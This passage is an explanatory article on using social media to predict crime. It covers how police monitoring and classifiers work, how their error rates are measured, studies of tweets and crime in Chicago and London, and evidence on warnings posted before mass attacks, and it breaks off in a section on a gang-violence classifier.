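# Predicting crime from social media: accuracy, fairness and civil liberties when police monitor online speech

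## What predicting crime from social media means

Predicting crime from social media means using people's online posts, accounts and contacts to estimate where crime will happen, who will commit it, or whether a particular message announces it. Police departments, security agencies and schools do this, usually with software from private companies. It combines social media monitoring and predictive policing, which also exist separately. In social media monitoring, an authority, or someone acting for it, systematically collects and reviews people's online posts, accounts or contacts. Predictive policing uses data and statistical models to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Most published evidence on the combination comes from the United States.

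### From post to police visit

An invented case shows the steps in such a prediction. Danny is seventeen and plays basketball for his high school. On Thursday evening he writes on a public account: "Tomorrow night we murder Northgate. Nobody walks out." Northgate is the rival school. On Friday morning two police officers knock on his mother's door.

First, a monitoring vendor (a company that collects social media data and sells search, alerts or analysis to authorities) copies Danny's post minutes after he publishes it. This requires no court order. Finklea (2022), in *Law Enforcement and Technology*, a report for the US Congress, compares a post without audience restrictions to a sign in someone's yard. The copy can also outlast the original, so the police may still have Danny's joke if he deletes it at nine o'clock. The New York City Police Department defends this in *Social Network Analysis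 Tools* (2026), its public policy on such software, because officers may otherwise miss information when users remove posts or platforms delete accounts.

No department can read everything, so the software next filters out nearly all posts, keeping those that match a list of words, places or accounts. Danny's local police have asked for any post that pairs a violent word with the name of a nearby school, and his post does. Many products do little more than this. According to *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring* (2024), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute that is critical of the practice, monitoring tools often pick out threats by key words and phrases. This discards the context an officer would need to tell a threat from talk about a video game.

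Better products also use a classifier, a program that sorts items, here posts or accounts, into categories such as "threat" and "not a threat". It typically gives each post a score, and a post counts as a threat if its score reaches a cut-off that someone chose in advance. Danny's post scores 0.81 and the cut-off is 0.70, so it counts as a threat.

The software now sends an analyst an alert containing the text, the account name and perhaps a location. The alert does not include Danny's previous post, a photograph of the team's game schedule.

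The mistake is easiest to correct during human review. The analyst could scroll down, see the schedule and close the alert in half a minute. But she has forty more waiting, and she would get no credit for dismissing a joke but would be publicly blamed for dismissing a real threat, so she passes the alert on.

The last step is action, which can range from a call to the school to an arrest. The NYPD tells its officers that information from these tools may generate leads but does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest or a search warrant. This rule limits arrests and searches, but it would not have helped Danny, because American police do not need probable cause to knock on a door and ask questions.

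### Three kinds of prediction

Danny's case is an example of threat detection, which means flagging single posts that may announce violence or another crime. The prediction is about one message, and the police want to know whether its author means it.

A place forecast is a prediction that a type of crime is more likely in one area than in others. The system might count how many people post from each neighborhood, at what hours and about what, and feed those counts into a statistical model. The model produces a map, which police usually use to send patrol cars to certain blocks. Danny's message would be one of thousands, so it would hardly affect the forecast, and the model would not need his name.

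A person score is a label or number that rates how dangerous someone is thought to be, or whether they are thought to belong to a particular group. An analyst or a program might go through years of Danny's posts, photographs and online friends and label him "high risk" or a gang member. A threat alert about Friday's game is no longer useful once the game is over, but a score can affect him for years.

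Sacco and Finklea, researchers for Congress, ask in *Law Enforcement Investigations of Extremist Calls to Action on Social Media* how useful social media information can be for predicting who might carry out a violent act, or where. Detecting threats should be treated separately from predicting who will be violent, even though a threatening post has an author. Someone can post a sincere threat and never act on it, and a dangerous person may post nothing threatening. A system that accurately identifies threatening posts may therefore be useless for judging how dangerous people are.

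The consequences of a mistake differ too. A bad place forecast sends a patrol to a street that did not need one, but a bad person score can do more harm. *Fighting Pre-Crime*, a January 2026 law journal article by Spitler, describes a Florida case in which an algorithm that drew on school records, among other data, marked a boy as likely to break the law, though he had committed no serious offense. Officers began turning up unannounced at his parents' home, sometimes several times a day, until the family moved away.

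Looking up a named suspect's posts after a crime is different from predicting crime. The posts serve as evidence, much as a phone bill would, and a court can eventually test them. Finklea treats investigation and intelligence gathering as separate uses. The same software may serve both, depending on what the officer is trying to find out. The NYPD says its tools can reveal unknown connections among suspects in an assault by several people, which is investigation. It also describes checking the profile of a terrorist who has struck in another city for links to New York, and allocating resources based on what it finds. That starts as a look-up and ends as a prediction about New York.

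The other related practice is ordinary predictive policing, which uses crime reports and arrest records. Spitler counts social media posts as one more data source for predictive policing, which is a fair description of what departments buy. But free speech objections apply much more strongly to a system that uses posts, because posts show what people chose to say, most of which is lawful, while arrest records show what police did about a suspected crime.

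### Borderline cases

An officer who follows a local rapper on social media needs no special software and, as the Brennan Center points out, often not even an account. Checking the rapper's page every morning for a gang unit counts as monitoring, but a single look out of curiosity does not, because it isn't systematic. Whether the monitoring is also prediction depends on what the officer does with the posts. Reading each new lyric for signs of a coming shooting is threat detection by eye. Listing the people who appear beside the rapper in videos as associates produces a person score, even though no computer has calculated anything. In both cases the officer is in effect doing a classifier's job, and probably nobody has measured the error rate.

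A keyword alert on a protest hashtag is monitoring, but it is harder to call it crime prediction. Police who use it to estimate turnout and decide which streets to close are forecasting a march, which is not a crime. Agencies call this "situational awareness". It becomes threat detection when someone searches the posts for violence, as FBI agents did during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, according to Finklea. That August, Chicago set up a 20-person police unit to prevent further looting by watching pages and accounts that had been associated with organizing it.

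A monitoring program's stated purpose is only a limited guide to what it collects. In 2020, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agents tried to predict threats from social media and other open sources. DHS lawyers later reviewed their work and found, according to the Brennan Center, that the agents had often gathered information of limited value, including memes, hyperbole and constitutionally protected political speech. Although the agents set out to detect threats, the result looks a good deal like the hashtag alert.

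If a classmate sees Danny's post and calls the police, that is a tip rather than monitoring, because no authority collected the post. The last two steps, human review and action, are the same. The Brennan Center, a firm critic of monitoring, accepts that a specific and credible threat in a public post can justify an FBI investigation once someone brings it to the bureau's attention. The distinction is less clear when a platform finds the threat itself. US law lets companies hand over user data if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A company that found the threat while enforcing its own rules acted much like the classmate, but one that was scanning at the request of the police was monitoring for an authority.

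### Counting a system's mistakes

Five terms are enough to describe how well any of these systems works. In an invented example, a classifier reads 1,000 posts, of which 20 are real threats.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined items that are of the kind sought, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent. Recall is the share of the items sought that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. A false positive is a harmless post or person that the system flags, and here there are 49. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

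The last two figures describe the same 49 mistakes. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its product wrongly flags only 5 percent of harmless posts, while the analyst who opens the alerts finds that three in four are false. The first figure is a share of all harmless posts, and the second is a share of all alerts. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system sorts correctly, is an even worse guide, because this classifier scores 94.7 percent while a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent.

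Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower one would catch some of the four missed threats but also flag more jokes about basketball. Where to set it depends on what follows an alert, since a second look by an analyst does much less harm than a visit from armed officers.

The table also assumes that somebody knows which 20 posts are real threats. In practice, researchers often have people read and label the posts, so "precision" measures agreement with those readers, who may be as wrong about Danny as the analyst was. Scores for people predict future behavior, which police can change by acting on the score. If officers visit a high-scoring man and he then commits no crime, either the visit prevented one or the score was wrong, and his case alone cannot show which.

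### Who does the monitoring

Local police do much of this monitoring. The NYPD uses tools from two vendors, ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs. Its draft policy stated that the tools do not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department removed that sentence from the final version after public comments pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term. It did not restore the sentence when it revised the policy in February 2026 to comply with a new city law. New Yorkers therefore cannot learn from the policy whether a classifier screens their posts before an officer sees them.

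The FBI has had agreements with the vendors Dataminr and ZeroFox, and DHS runs its own situational-awareness programs. The State Department requires nearly all visa applicants to disclose their social media account names, a rule the Brennan Center estimated affects about 15 million people a year. School districts buy alerts about their students, which schools can pass to the police.

Vendors serve all of these customers. Much of what outsiders know about the vendors comes from public records requests. The Brennan Center's *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies* draws on requests to police in Boston, New York, Los Angeles, Baltimore and Washington. The products can send ongoing reports on a topic, group or person, map who associates with whom, and send alerts about images, including single emojis.

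### History and scale

Police first used social media largely to publish information. A survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP, 2010) found that 81 percent of responding agencies used it and 35 percent had a policy on it. *Role of Social Media in Law Enforcement Significant and Growing* (2012), a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells data tools to police, found that four in five respondents were using it in investigations by July 2012. In 2015 the IACP found that over half of agencies used it for listening or monitoring. Platforms began cutting off access to their data for Geofeedia and other vendors in 2016.

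Government demand for social media monitoring has continued. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, critics faulted DHS for missing threats that people had discussed openly online, and the department considered hiring private companies to help analyze posts. *Ending the Social Media Surveillance Loophole*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reports that federal use of social media against dissenters and opponents has soared since January 2025. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, December 2026) describes plans by the immigration agency ICE to watch social media in real time.

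It is not known how many police departments now try to predict crime from social media. The most recent detailed national figures appear to be those in the Urban Institute and IACP's *2016 Law Enforcement Use of Social Media Survey*, which 539 agencies in 48 states answered. Of these, 70 percent used social media to gather intelligence for investigations, 72 percent to monitor public sentiment and 76 percent to ask for crime tips. The most common use, at 91 percent, was warning the public about safety problems, so an overall figure for "social media use" mostly counts departments with a Facebook page. None of the categories separates prediction from ordinary detective work.

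In 2022, Finklea reported that data were still lacking on the extent of police use of social media. Some observers described growth, while others described agencies that held back for fear of seeming to spy on the public. In February 2024 the Brennan Center looked for written rules at 328 agencies, covering every US city of more than 100,000 people, and found relevant policies on the websites of 162. The others may have unpublished rules or none, and some may not monitor anyone.

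## Whether online posts give warning of crime

The strongest case for reading posts like Danny's has four premises.

1. Some offenders reveal their plans online, and other people's posts reveal conditions in which crime is likely.
2. Software can pick these posts out.
3. Police can then act on them in time, and usefully.
4. The gain exceeds the harm.

The argument for monitoring posts holds even if most offenders do not announce their crimes, as long as the police stop enough of those who do. Preventing a single school shooting would justify reading many posts that reveal no threat.

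The argument holds only if its premises are true of the same posts. A message that a gunman posts as he begins his attack supports the first premise but not the third. The third premise also depends on a comparison with the reports of threats that police already get from mothers, classmates and coworkers, because monitoring is useful only for what it adds to them.

Whether software can pick out the posts is a question about classifiers, and whether the gain exceeds the harm depends partly on how many harmless people the police bother. Records of past crimes can test the first and third premises, which concern offenders and police.

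### Tweets and crime in Chicago

The evidence on conditions comes from forecasts of where crime will occur. In *Predicting crime using Twitter and kernel density estimation*, Gerber (2014), a computer scientist then at the University of Virginia, tested whether tweets could improve the maps that police already draw from past crimes. The US Army funded the work. Gerber gathered the 60,876 crimes that Chicago police documented from January to March 2013 and 1,528,184 tweets with GPS coordinates inside the city from the same months.

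His baseline was a hot-spot map made with a standard technique called kernel density estimation. The technique is like dropping a small mound of sand on the map at the site of each of last month's burglaries. Where burglaries cluster, the mounds overlap, and the height of the sand at any point represents the burglary density there.

For the tweets, he divided the city into squares 1,000 meters on a side and combined a month of tweets from each square into one document. He then used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together without being given the topics in advance. It estimated how much of each square's text belonged to each of several hundred topics. In the square containing O'Hare Airport, the strongest topic made up 34 percent of the text, and its leading words included "flight", "plane", "gate" and "terminal".

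He then joined the two sources in a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

Probability of a crime at a point = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁ × (crime density at the point) + β₂ × (local share of topic 1) + β₃ × (local share of topic 2) + …

The model learns the weights, the βs, by comparing places where the crime occurred during the month with a grid of points where it did not. For criminal damage, one topic received a weight of 2.79. If that topic made up a fifth (an invented figure) of the talk in a square, it would add 2.79 × 0.2, or about 0.56, to z and multiply the odds of criminal damage there by about 1.75.

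Gerber trained each model on 31 days of data, forecast the next day's crime, then moved forward a day and repeated this. He used February's results to choose the number of topics for each type of crime and tested the models on March. This was good practice, because tuning and testing on the same days would have exaggerated how much the tweets improved the forecasts.

His accuracy measure, the area under a curve, can be understood by supposing that officers watch every spot in Chicago in order, from most to least threatened. The score is 1 minus the average share of the city they must cover before reaching a crime, so a random ranking scores about 0.50. For theft, the old map scored 0.71, which means officers would have covered an average of 29 percent of Chicago before reaching a theft. With tweets, the score rose to 0.74 and the share fell to 26 percent.

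| Crime type | Crimes in March test | Crime map only | Crime map plus tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 4,776 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Battery | 4,355 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Criminal damage | 2,255 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Burglary | 1,223 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Robbery | 763 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Kidnapping | 19 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Homicide | 16 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Stalking | 11 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Intimidation | 9 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

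Adding tweets improved the score for 19 of the 25 crime types, the result that made the news, but for eight of those 19 the improvement was 0.01. Most of the largest changes, up or down, were for crimes with only a handful of cases, where chance matters a lot. If 19 kidnappings were placed on the map at random, the score would typically be about 0.07 above or below 0.50, so the apparent harm to kidnapping forecasts and the apparent help with stalking may both mean little. The gains for theft, battery and burglary are small but real, because they come from thousands of cases and are much harder to put down to chance.

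These results are also less useful to a patrol commander than they look. Gerber warns that police cannot watch a large part of a city, so only the highest-ranked areas matter in practice. The tweets helped most with theft when officers covered 30 percent of Chicago, about 70 square miles. They helped most with narcotics offenses at 11 percent, which is more realistic but still about 26 square miles.

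Several topics that influenced the study's predictions seem to refer to places in Chicago. The leading words of the topic with the weight of 2.79 for criminal damage were "center", "united", "blackhawks" and "bulls". The Blackhawks and Bulls play at the United Center arena. For theft, a topic about the city's aquarium and planetarium lowered the predicted risk. For prostitution, a heavily weighted topic contained "lounge", "studios", "village" and "ukrainian". Gerber found it hard to interpret, but Ukrainian Village is a Chicago neighborhood.

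The model had learned where people were, so it could work without anyone in the arena square writing about vandalism, and apparently few did. Gerber, who had expected to find no effect, said in Nextgov's *How Twitter Could Help Police Departments Predict Crime* (2014) that in the thousands of tweets he had read, "you don't see people saying things like, 'I'm going to rob somebody tonight.'"

Gerber compared his tweet-based model with a map of past crimes that did not show arenas, bars or museums. Chicago police presumably already know where the arena is, and his results don't show how much of the improvement could have come from a city directory instead of tweets. The model also averaged a month of tweets, so it could not distinguish a game night from a night with no event. Gerber lists the timing of posts among the things that future work should add.

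### London and later studies

Complaints about a neighborhood are a natural place to check whether the text of a tweet is useful to police beyond the tweet's location. Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2016), in *Crime Sensing with Big Data*, studied such complaints in 28 London boroughs. They drew on "broken windows", the theory that visible decay such as litter and graffiti invites crime. They used about 600,000 crimes that the Metropolitan Police recorded over the 12 months to August 2014, and 8.4 million tweets from the same boroughs. They counted the tweets that mentioned signs of decay, using key terms from interviews with residents. Before that, 700 paid online readers had checked which interview passages concerned decay.

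Adding the Twitter figures to census data such as unemployment raised the share of variation in crime that the model explained. For burglary of homes, it rose from 0.48 to 0.67. But across London, boroughs and months with fewer complaint tweets had more crime, the opposite of what one would expect if complaints gave warning of crime.

Williams and his coauthors had half expected this, and analysed low-crime and high-crime boroughs separately. In low-crime boroughs, complaints rose along with criminal damage, thefts from vehicles, drug possession and violence. In high-crime boroughs, complaints were fewer where burglary and vehicle theft were higher. The researchers suggest that people in low-crime areas notice new graffiti and mention it, while people in high-crime areas have stopped remarking on it. A forecasting system built on complaints would work tolerably well in low-crime boroughs,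 which need it least, but in high-crime boroughs it would wrongly predict less crime where people complained less. They also note that the low-crime result may arise because the residents who tweet about vandalism are the ones who report it to the police.

The London study compared tweets and crimes from the same month, so it did not forecast crime. When Williams and colleagues used one month's tweets to predict the next month's crime, the model fitted less well. Estimating the current month's burglaries is useful to criminologists, but less so to the police, who already have the burglary reports.

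Some other studies use tweets only to count people, ignoring the words. Williams and his coauthors describe work on Leeds by Malleson and Andresen, who used tweets to estimate how many people were out and found hot spots of violent crime that conventional data had missed. This is a sensible use because a street with ten assaults and a huge crowd is safer than one with ten assaults and almost nobody there. Studies disagree on whether more tweets mean more violence. Bendler and colleagues found that assaults were associated with an absence of tweets, while Williams, Burnap and Sloan found more violence where there were more tweets, probably because tweet volume stands in for population in monthly figures.

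*Improving Crime Count Forecasts Using Twitter and Taxi Data* (2020), a study of New York, added tweets, taxi trips and check-ins on the location app Foursquare to a forecasting model. Together they improved forecasts of property crime but not of violent crime. Because the gain came from all three sources combined, it does not show whether the tweets were needed. Wang and Li (2022), in *Could social medias reflect acquisitive crime patterns in London?*, also combine Twitter with Foursquare. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022), a survey of data science on cities, describes several encouraging Twitter studies, including one covering more than 2,300 small areas of Los Angeles, but cautions that not all such studies reached positive conclusions.

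For places, the first premise is true in a weak form, because posts show where crowds gather and crowds attract some kinds of crime. There is almost no evidence on the third premise. A place forecast always arrives in time, but its usefulness depends on whether patrols sent by the better map prevent more crime than patrols sent by the old one. "We did not address whether this reduces crime," Gerber, whom the New York police had already contacted, said in *Researchers use Twitter to predict crime* (2014). He called that question one of the next steps.

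### What attackers disclose beforehand

Robbers may not post their plans online, but people who commit mass shootings quite often tell someone beforehand that they intend to attack, which researchers call leakage. Leakage is the best evidence for the first premise, that online posts can give warning of crime.

In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, counting shootings in which four or more victims died. They used diaries, court files, news reports and social media posts, and at least three people coded each case. They found that 79 of the 170 shooters, or 46.5 percent, had communicated their intent to do harm beforehand, which is known as leakage. Leakage was far more common among younger shooters, occurring in 18 of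 the 21 cases where the shooter was aged 20 or under. It also occurred in 12 of the 13 cases where the shooter attacked an elementary, middle or high school.

Those school figures are the strongest that a supporter of monitoring can cite, but most of the leaks were not online. Of the 79 shooters who leaked, 52 did so in person and 10 online. Many of the leaks were heard by girlfriends, wives, bosses and coworkers. Only 35 of the 79 threatened a shooting, and the other 44 spoke of violence in general. Even if all 10 online leaks came after 1998, a period with 101 shooters in the sample, software that read the whole internet could have found a stated intent for about one in ten of those shooters.

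That estimate is probably somewhat low for the present. Peterson and colleagues list only one mode of leakage for each leaker, so a shooter who both told a coworker and posted online may be missing from the ten. Their data end in 2019, and 27 of the 41 shooters they identified as social media users leaked in some way. They also relied on public records, which omit anything that neither reporters nor courts found.

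The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020, carried out by 180 people with guns, knives, vehicles or other weapons. Two thirds of the attackers (119) had made threatening or otherwise concerning communications. This category is much broader than leakage and includes drawings, videos, remarks about suicide, and statements that worried nobody until afterwards. Seventy-six of the 119 had threatened to harm someone, directly or indirectly, and 41 had threatened the eventual target, often without specifics.

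Here again, most of the warning signs were not online, or not only there. According to Gizmodo, almost a quarter of the attackers in the Secret Service study had posted concerning messages online, which is around forty people in five years, or eight a year in the whole United States. A system that found all of them in time and led to the right response would save many lives. But about eight a year is the most that such a system could find for this kind of attack, and that figure includes people whose posts nobody could have acted on.

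### Early and vague, or clear and late

Only 13 of the attackers in the Secret Service study communicated that an attack was imminent, and some of those warnings were vague or came only minutes before the attack.

The standard example is the man who murdered worshippers at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. He had posted hatred of Jews and immigrants on Gab, a social network, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a study of his warning behavior, found that only his last post amounted to leakage, meaning that it revealed his intent to attack. That post ended with "I'm going in", and he published it about a minute before he entered, or five minutes before according to the Secret Service. He had posted less and less during the preceding week and nothing the day before. He seems to have cared about secrecy and kept any explicit plan off the site while there was still time to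 intervene.

Whether his final post counts as a warning depends on the definition. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on killings by partners, uses a broader term, "leaking", for any behavior that reveals violent fantasies, intentions or preparations, provided other people could have observed it early enough to intervene. The Pittsburgh post does not meet that requirement. A leakage percentage that includes such posts accurately describes attackers' behavior, but it is misleading as an argument for monitoring.

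Early warning signs are too common to identify who will attack. Ten years before a gunman killed nine people in a bar district in Dayton, Ohio, in 2019, he had written a list of classmates to kill. His later posts and his music had violent themes, but the other members of the band he sang in took the lyrics as a joke. A man who killed police officers in July 2016 had posted calls for revolution on several platforms, along with advice on nutrition and fitness. The relevant posts are easy to pick out after an attack, but beforehand, as *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out, a great many people show the same patterns and only a tiny fraction ever attack.

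Some attackers do give clear, early warning, and the argument for monitoring rests on these cases. One boy told friends online that he would kill his father and attack a school the next day. Two and a half hours before the attack, he told them the exact time he would leave the house. The white supremacist who killed ten people in a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 had posted about his plans for months on Discord, a chat service. But Discord users can close their channels to outsiders, and a vendor that copies public posts cannot read closed channels. The boy's friends knew his name, his target and the time, and could have called the police without any monitoring software.

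Wider monitoring could also reduce the number of warnings. Somebody as careful as the Pittsburgh attacker has good reason to post less if he believes the police are reading. Peterson and colleagues raise a related worry about young and suicidal people. In their data, shooters who had previously been in counseling had seven times the odds of leaking, and they conclude that leakage is better understood as a cry for help than as a bid for fame. If so, many will keep leaking even if police are watching, which favors monitoring. But if leaks lead to arrest or expulsion, they expect others to keep quiet. They recommend crisis care and anonymous reporting systems in schools, and there is evidence that students report more when they have such systems.

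### When somebody already knew

If most warnings reach friends and relatives, whether police lacked information or failed to use it depends on what happened next. The Secret Service study offers a rough count of how often concerns were passed on. Of the 180 attackers, 125 had worried somebody beforehand, including family members in 87 cases. In 76 cases, an observer told someone in a position to respond, such as a police officer, school official, employer or platform administrator. For 39 attackers, word of behavior serious enough to need an immediate response never reached anyone in such a position.

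Monitoring is best suited to those 39 cases, at least where the behavior took place online. The Secret Service, however, concluded that officials should encourage bystanders to report. The 76 cases, about twice as many, are a different problem, because somebody had passed the warning on and the attack still happened.

The murder of 17 students and staff at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018 belongs with the 76. The attacker had said, online and in person, that he felt like killing people and would be the next school shooter. In the three months before the attack, the guardians he lived with called the police twice about guns he had bought, and a friend of his late mother told the authorities that she feared he was "a Columbine in the making". An alert about his posts would have given one more warning to people who already had several and had not followed them up.

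The El Paso shooting is harder to classify. In August 2019 a 21-year-old man shot dead 23 people at a superstore there, having uploaded a manifesto beforehand. About six weeks earlier, according to lawyers for his family, his mother had called the local police because he had just bought a rifle and she doubted he was mature enough to own it. The officer asked whether he was suicidal or had made threats. She said no, and the officer told her that he owned the gun legally, without asking for her name or his. A call six weeks ahead is far more useful than a manifesto on the day. Still, it is not obvious what a better officer could have done, since the gun was legal and the mother reported no threat. If police had looked up the son's posts, the value of the search would have depended on what he had written by then. A tip and a targeted search might have worked together here, and police did not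 need bulk monitoring to find his name.

The third premise also requires that police can do something useful with a warning. Twelve of the attackers in the Secret Service study had lost a gun or a weapons permit, or had been ordered to give up a weapon. Nine of them later used firearms in their attacks. After a domestic violence incident, a court ordered one to surrender his guns, and he gave them to a friend.

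These figures are less damning than they look, because the study includes only people who went on to attack. If taking away guns had stopped a hundred other people, none of them would appear in it. For the same reason, the 76 attackers who were reported cannot show how often reporting works, though their cases do show that detection was not enough to stop them.

### January 6

The attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 is the most important officially documented case of agencies seeing warnings and not acting on them. Supporters of Donald Trump had discussed violence in open forums for weeks. In June 2023 Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, published an investigation titled *Planned in Plain Sight*. According to the committee's announcement, *Peters Report Finds Significant Intelligence Failures by FBI and DHS*, the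 FBI and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security had received numerous tips and knew of significant posts threatening violence at the Capitol. The FBI issued only two limited intelligence documents, both on the night before the attack, and the Homeland Security office issued none about January 6.

In December 2020, the FBI received a tip that members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, would be in Washington on January 6 and that their "plan is to literally kill people", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, Homeland Security ignored huge amount of intelligence before Jan. 6 riot* (2023).

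The investigation found that both agencies had the power to read public posts, although some officials had claimed that they lacked the authority to monitor social media. The agencies' guidelines also required them to report certain threats. Lawfare's *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6* divides the committee's explanation into a failure to recognize the threat, a reluctance to use existing powers, and poor communication within and between agencies. Only the reluctance has much to do with the amount of monitoring, and overcoming it would have required no new law or software.

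Internal emails show that even after rioters had broken into the Capitol, Homeland Security analysts were still struggling to decide whether posts calling for violence there were reportable. Only months before, agents of the same department had been collecting memes and lawful political speech to detect threats. The office did not obviously have a shortage of posts. Criticism of the earlier collection may have made analysts timid about reporting, though the lack of a workable test for a true threat would explain both failures. After the attack, Homeland Security was interested in hiring companies to analyze more posts, which addressed neither the timidity nor the lack of a test.

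Still, January 6 is a stronger argument for monitoring than the lone gunmen are. Many people planned it publicly for weeks, and their posts named a date and a building. The useful response, more officers and stronger barriers at the Capitol, would also have intruded little on civil liberties, because police would not have had to visit, arrest or score anyone for their posts. When a crowd is openly organizing around a place, police can learn from posts how to prepare without having to judge which speakers mean what they say.

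### Attacks that did not happen

None of these works documents an attack that police prevented by monitoring social media, but supporters of monitoring may fairly object that none could have. The leakage studies start from completed attacks, so they exclude every plot that monitoring stopped, and Gerber tested forecasts rather than patrols.

Secret Service officials say that most of their investigations now begin with online activity, according to Straight Arrow's *The Secret Service has a new problem*, and a post showing obsessive fixation or growing grievance can be enough to open a case without a direct threat. But the number of cases opened doesn't show whether monitoring prevented any attacks. Crediting monitoring with preventing an attack would require evidence that an officer or a program found the post before anyone reported it, and that the author had begun to prepare, for example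 by obtaining a weapon or choosing a date.

Without that second fact, almost any visit can be counted as a success, including the one to the high-scoring man who then commits no crime. Danny's local department could list his case in its annual report as an averted school attack. Departments could settle much of this by recording, for each alert they act on, whether someone had already reported the person and what the officers found. Publishing those records should also help vendors whose products work.

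## How software reads a single post

The case for monitoring depends on software that can pick out the few posts that matter. Police have had three kinds to choose from. Keyword alerts flag posts that contain words on a list. Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can follow written instructions about what to look for. A department may well use more than one, for example by using a word list to choose which posts to send to a language model.

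### Keyword alerts

Keyword matching can catch other forms of a word. A Twitter search for "hop" also returned "hopped", though not "hope". But keyword matching ignores context, so an alert for "murder" and "Northgate" would flag both Danny's post and a review of the murder mystery showing at the Northgate cinema.

Vendors keep their lists secret, so outsiders rarely find out how well such alerts work. Borradaile and Burkhardt (2020) reconstructed one such list in *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police*. In the summer of 2017 they requested public records from ten agencies that had reportedly had access to a monitoring product called DigitalStakeout. Several refused, citing exemptions for criminal investigations, and police in Yakima, Washington, replied that their officers had not used the software. Police in Corvallis, Oregon, a college town of about 54,000 people, sent log files with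 links to 7,240 social media posts that the software had collected over 13 months, with a three-month gap.

The posts came from three automatic searches, named "Narcotics", "Terror Report" and "LE Terms" (for law enforcement). The vendor chose the search terms, and the police did not know them. For the first two months, the narcotics log listed the word that triggered each alert, which revealed 39 keywords. To find the rest, the researchers collected location-tagged tweets posted within five miles of Corvallis over the same period and looked for words that appeared only in the flagged ones. If a flagged tweet contained only one such word, it had presumably triggered the alert. If it contained several, they picked the one that was most common across the flagged tweets.

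When tested against the keywords already known, the method recovered 28 of the 36 groups of related words. It missed "broken", which was so common that it also appeared in tweets the software had not flagged. With "broken" added, the reconstructed list accounted for 91 percent of the narcotics tweets.

Almost all the words were drug slang, and almost all also had an everyday meaning. "Broken" appeared in 184 of the 549 narcotics tweets that were still online, and 178 of those came from a weather bot reporting "broken clouds". "Hop" flagged only local breweries, of which Corvallis has many. "Bowl" flagged people who were bowling or eating from bowls, and "party" flagged #kidsparty and #pizzaparty. The matches that concerned drugs were also of little use to the police. Of the 56 word groups, 15 related to marijuana, which was legal for recreational use in Oregon throughout the period, and many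 of the marijuana tweets were advertisements from licensed shops.

The search for law enforcement terms was meant to cover Benton County, Oregon, but it also collected tweets from users in Benton City, Washington, and Bentonville, Arkansas. In many weeks, two of the searches collected exactly 100 results and then apparently switched off until the following week, so they would have missed a threat posted late in those weeks.

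Nobody in the department seems to have noticed, because officers rarely used DigitalStakeout and never looked at what its automatic searches had found, according to the usage logs. In February 2018, police did arrest someone over tweets that threatened a shooting on Oregon State University's Corvallis campus, but police learned of the tweets through an anonymous tip line.

The audit covered one small town using DigitalStakeout's default settings, so it is a limited test of the software. The department could have quickly blocked the weather bot, which would have removed about a third of the narcotics alerts. Alerts from posts about breweries and birthday parties are harder to remove, because slang borrows ordinary words and any list of slang will also catch people using those words in the ordinary way. The audit also can't show how many posts about drug dealing the list missed, so the list's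 recall is unknown.

Borradaile and Burkhardt also looked at which users the alerts flagged. Coders judged each user's race from names, photographs and posts. The table shows how the people flagged in the narcotics and terror searches compare with other Twitter users who had tagged their location in Corvallis, and with the city's residents.

| | Residents (2010 census) | Local Twitter users who tag their location | Flagged users |
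|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.8% | 71.8% | 78.9% |
| Black | 1.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Hispanic | 7.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% |

The flagged users did not differ significantly by race from local Twitter users, and if anything they were more often white. This is weak evidence that the word list was fair, because coders could judge the race of only 180 flagged users, and in so small a group only a large difference would have been significant.

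Local Twitter users who tagged their location seemed more often Black or Hispanic than the town as a whole, so any search that starts from their tweets covers a different population from the town's residents. The comparison is rough, because the census counts Hispanic origin separately from race and the coders judged users' race and ethnicity from their profiles. Some of the users may also have been visitors, and students use Twitter more than older residents do.

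### A classifier trained on one community

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples which words and combinations matter, so no one has to write a list. One well-documented attempt to detect threats this way began with the tweets of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member in Chicago who had posted more than 27,000 by the time she died in April 2014.

Social workers and computer scientists studied about 800 tweets from Barnes's network, posted in the weeks around a friend's death and then her own (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016, *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*). They hired two young men from a Chicago neighborhood with high rates of violence to explain the slang, tone and emoji. The social workers then sorted the tweets into 26 themes, which they later merged into aggression, grief and everything else.

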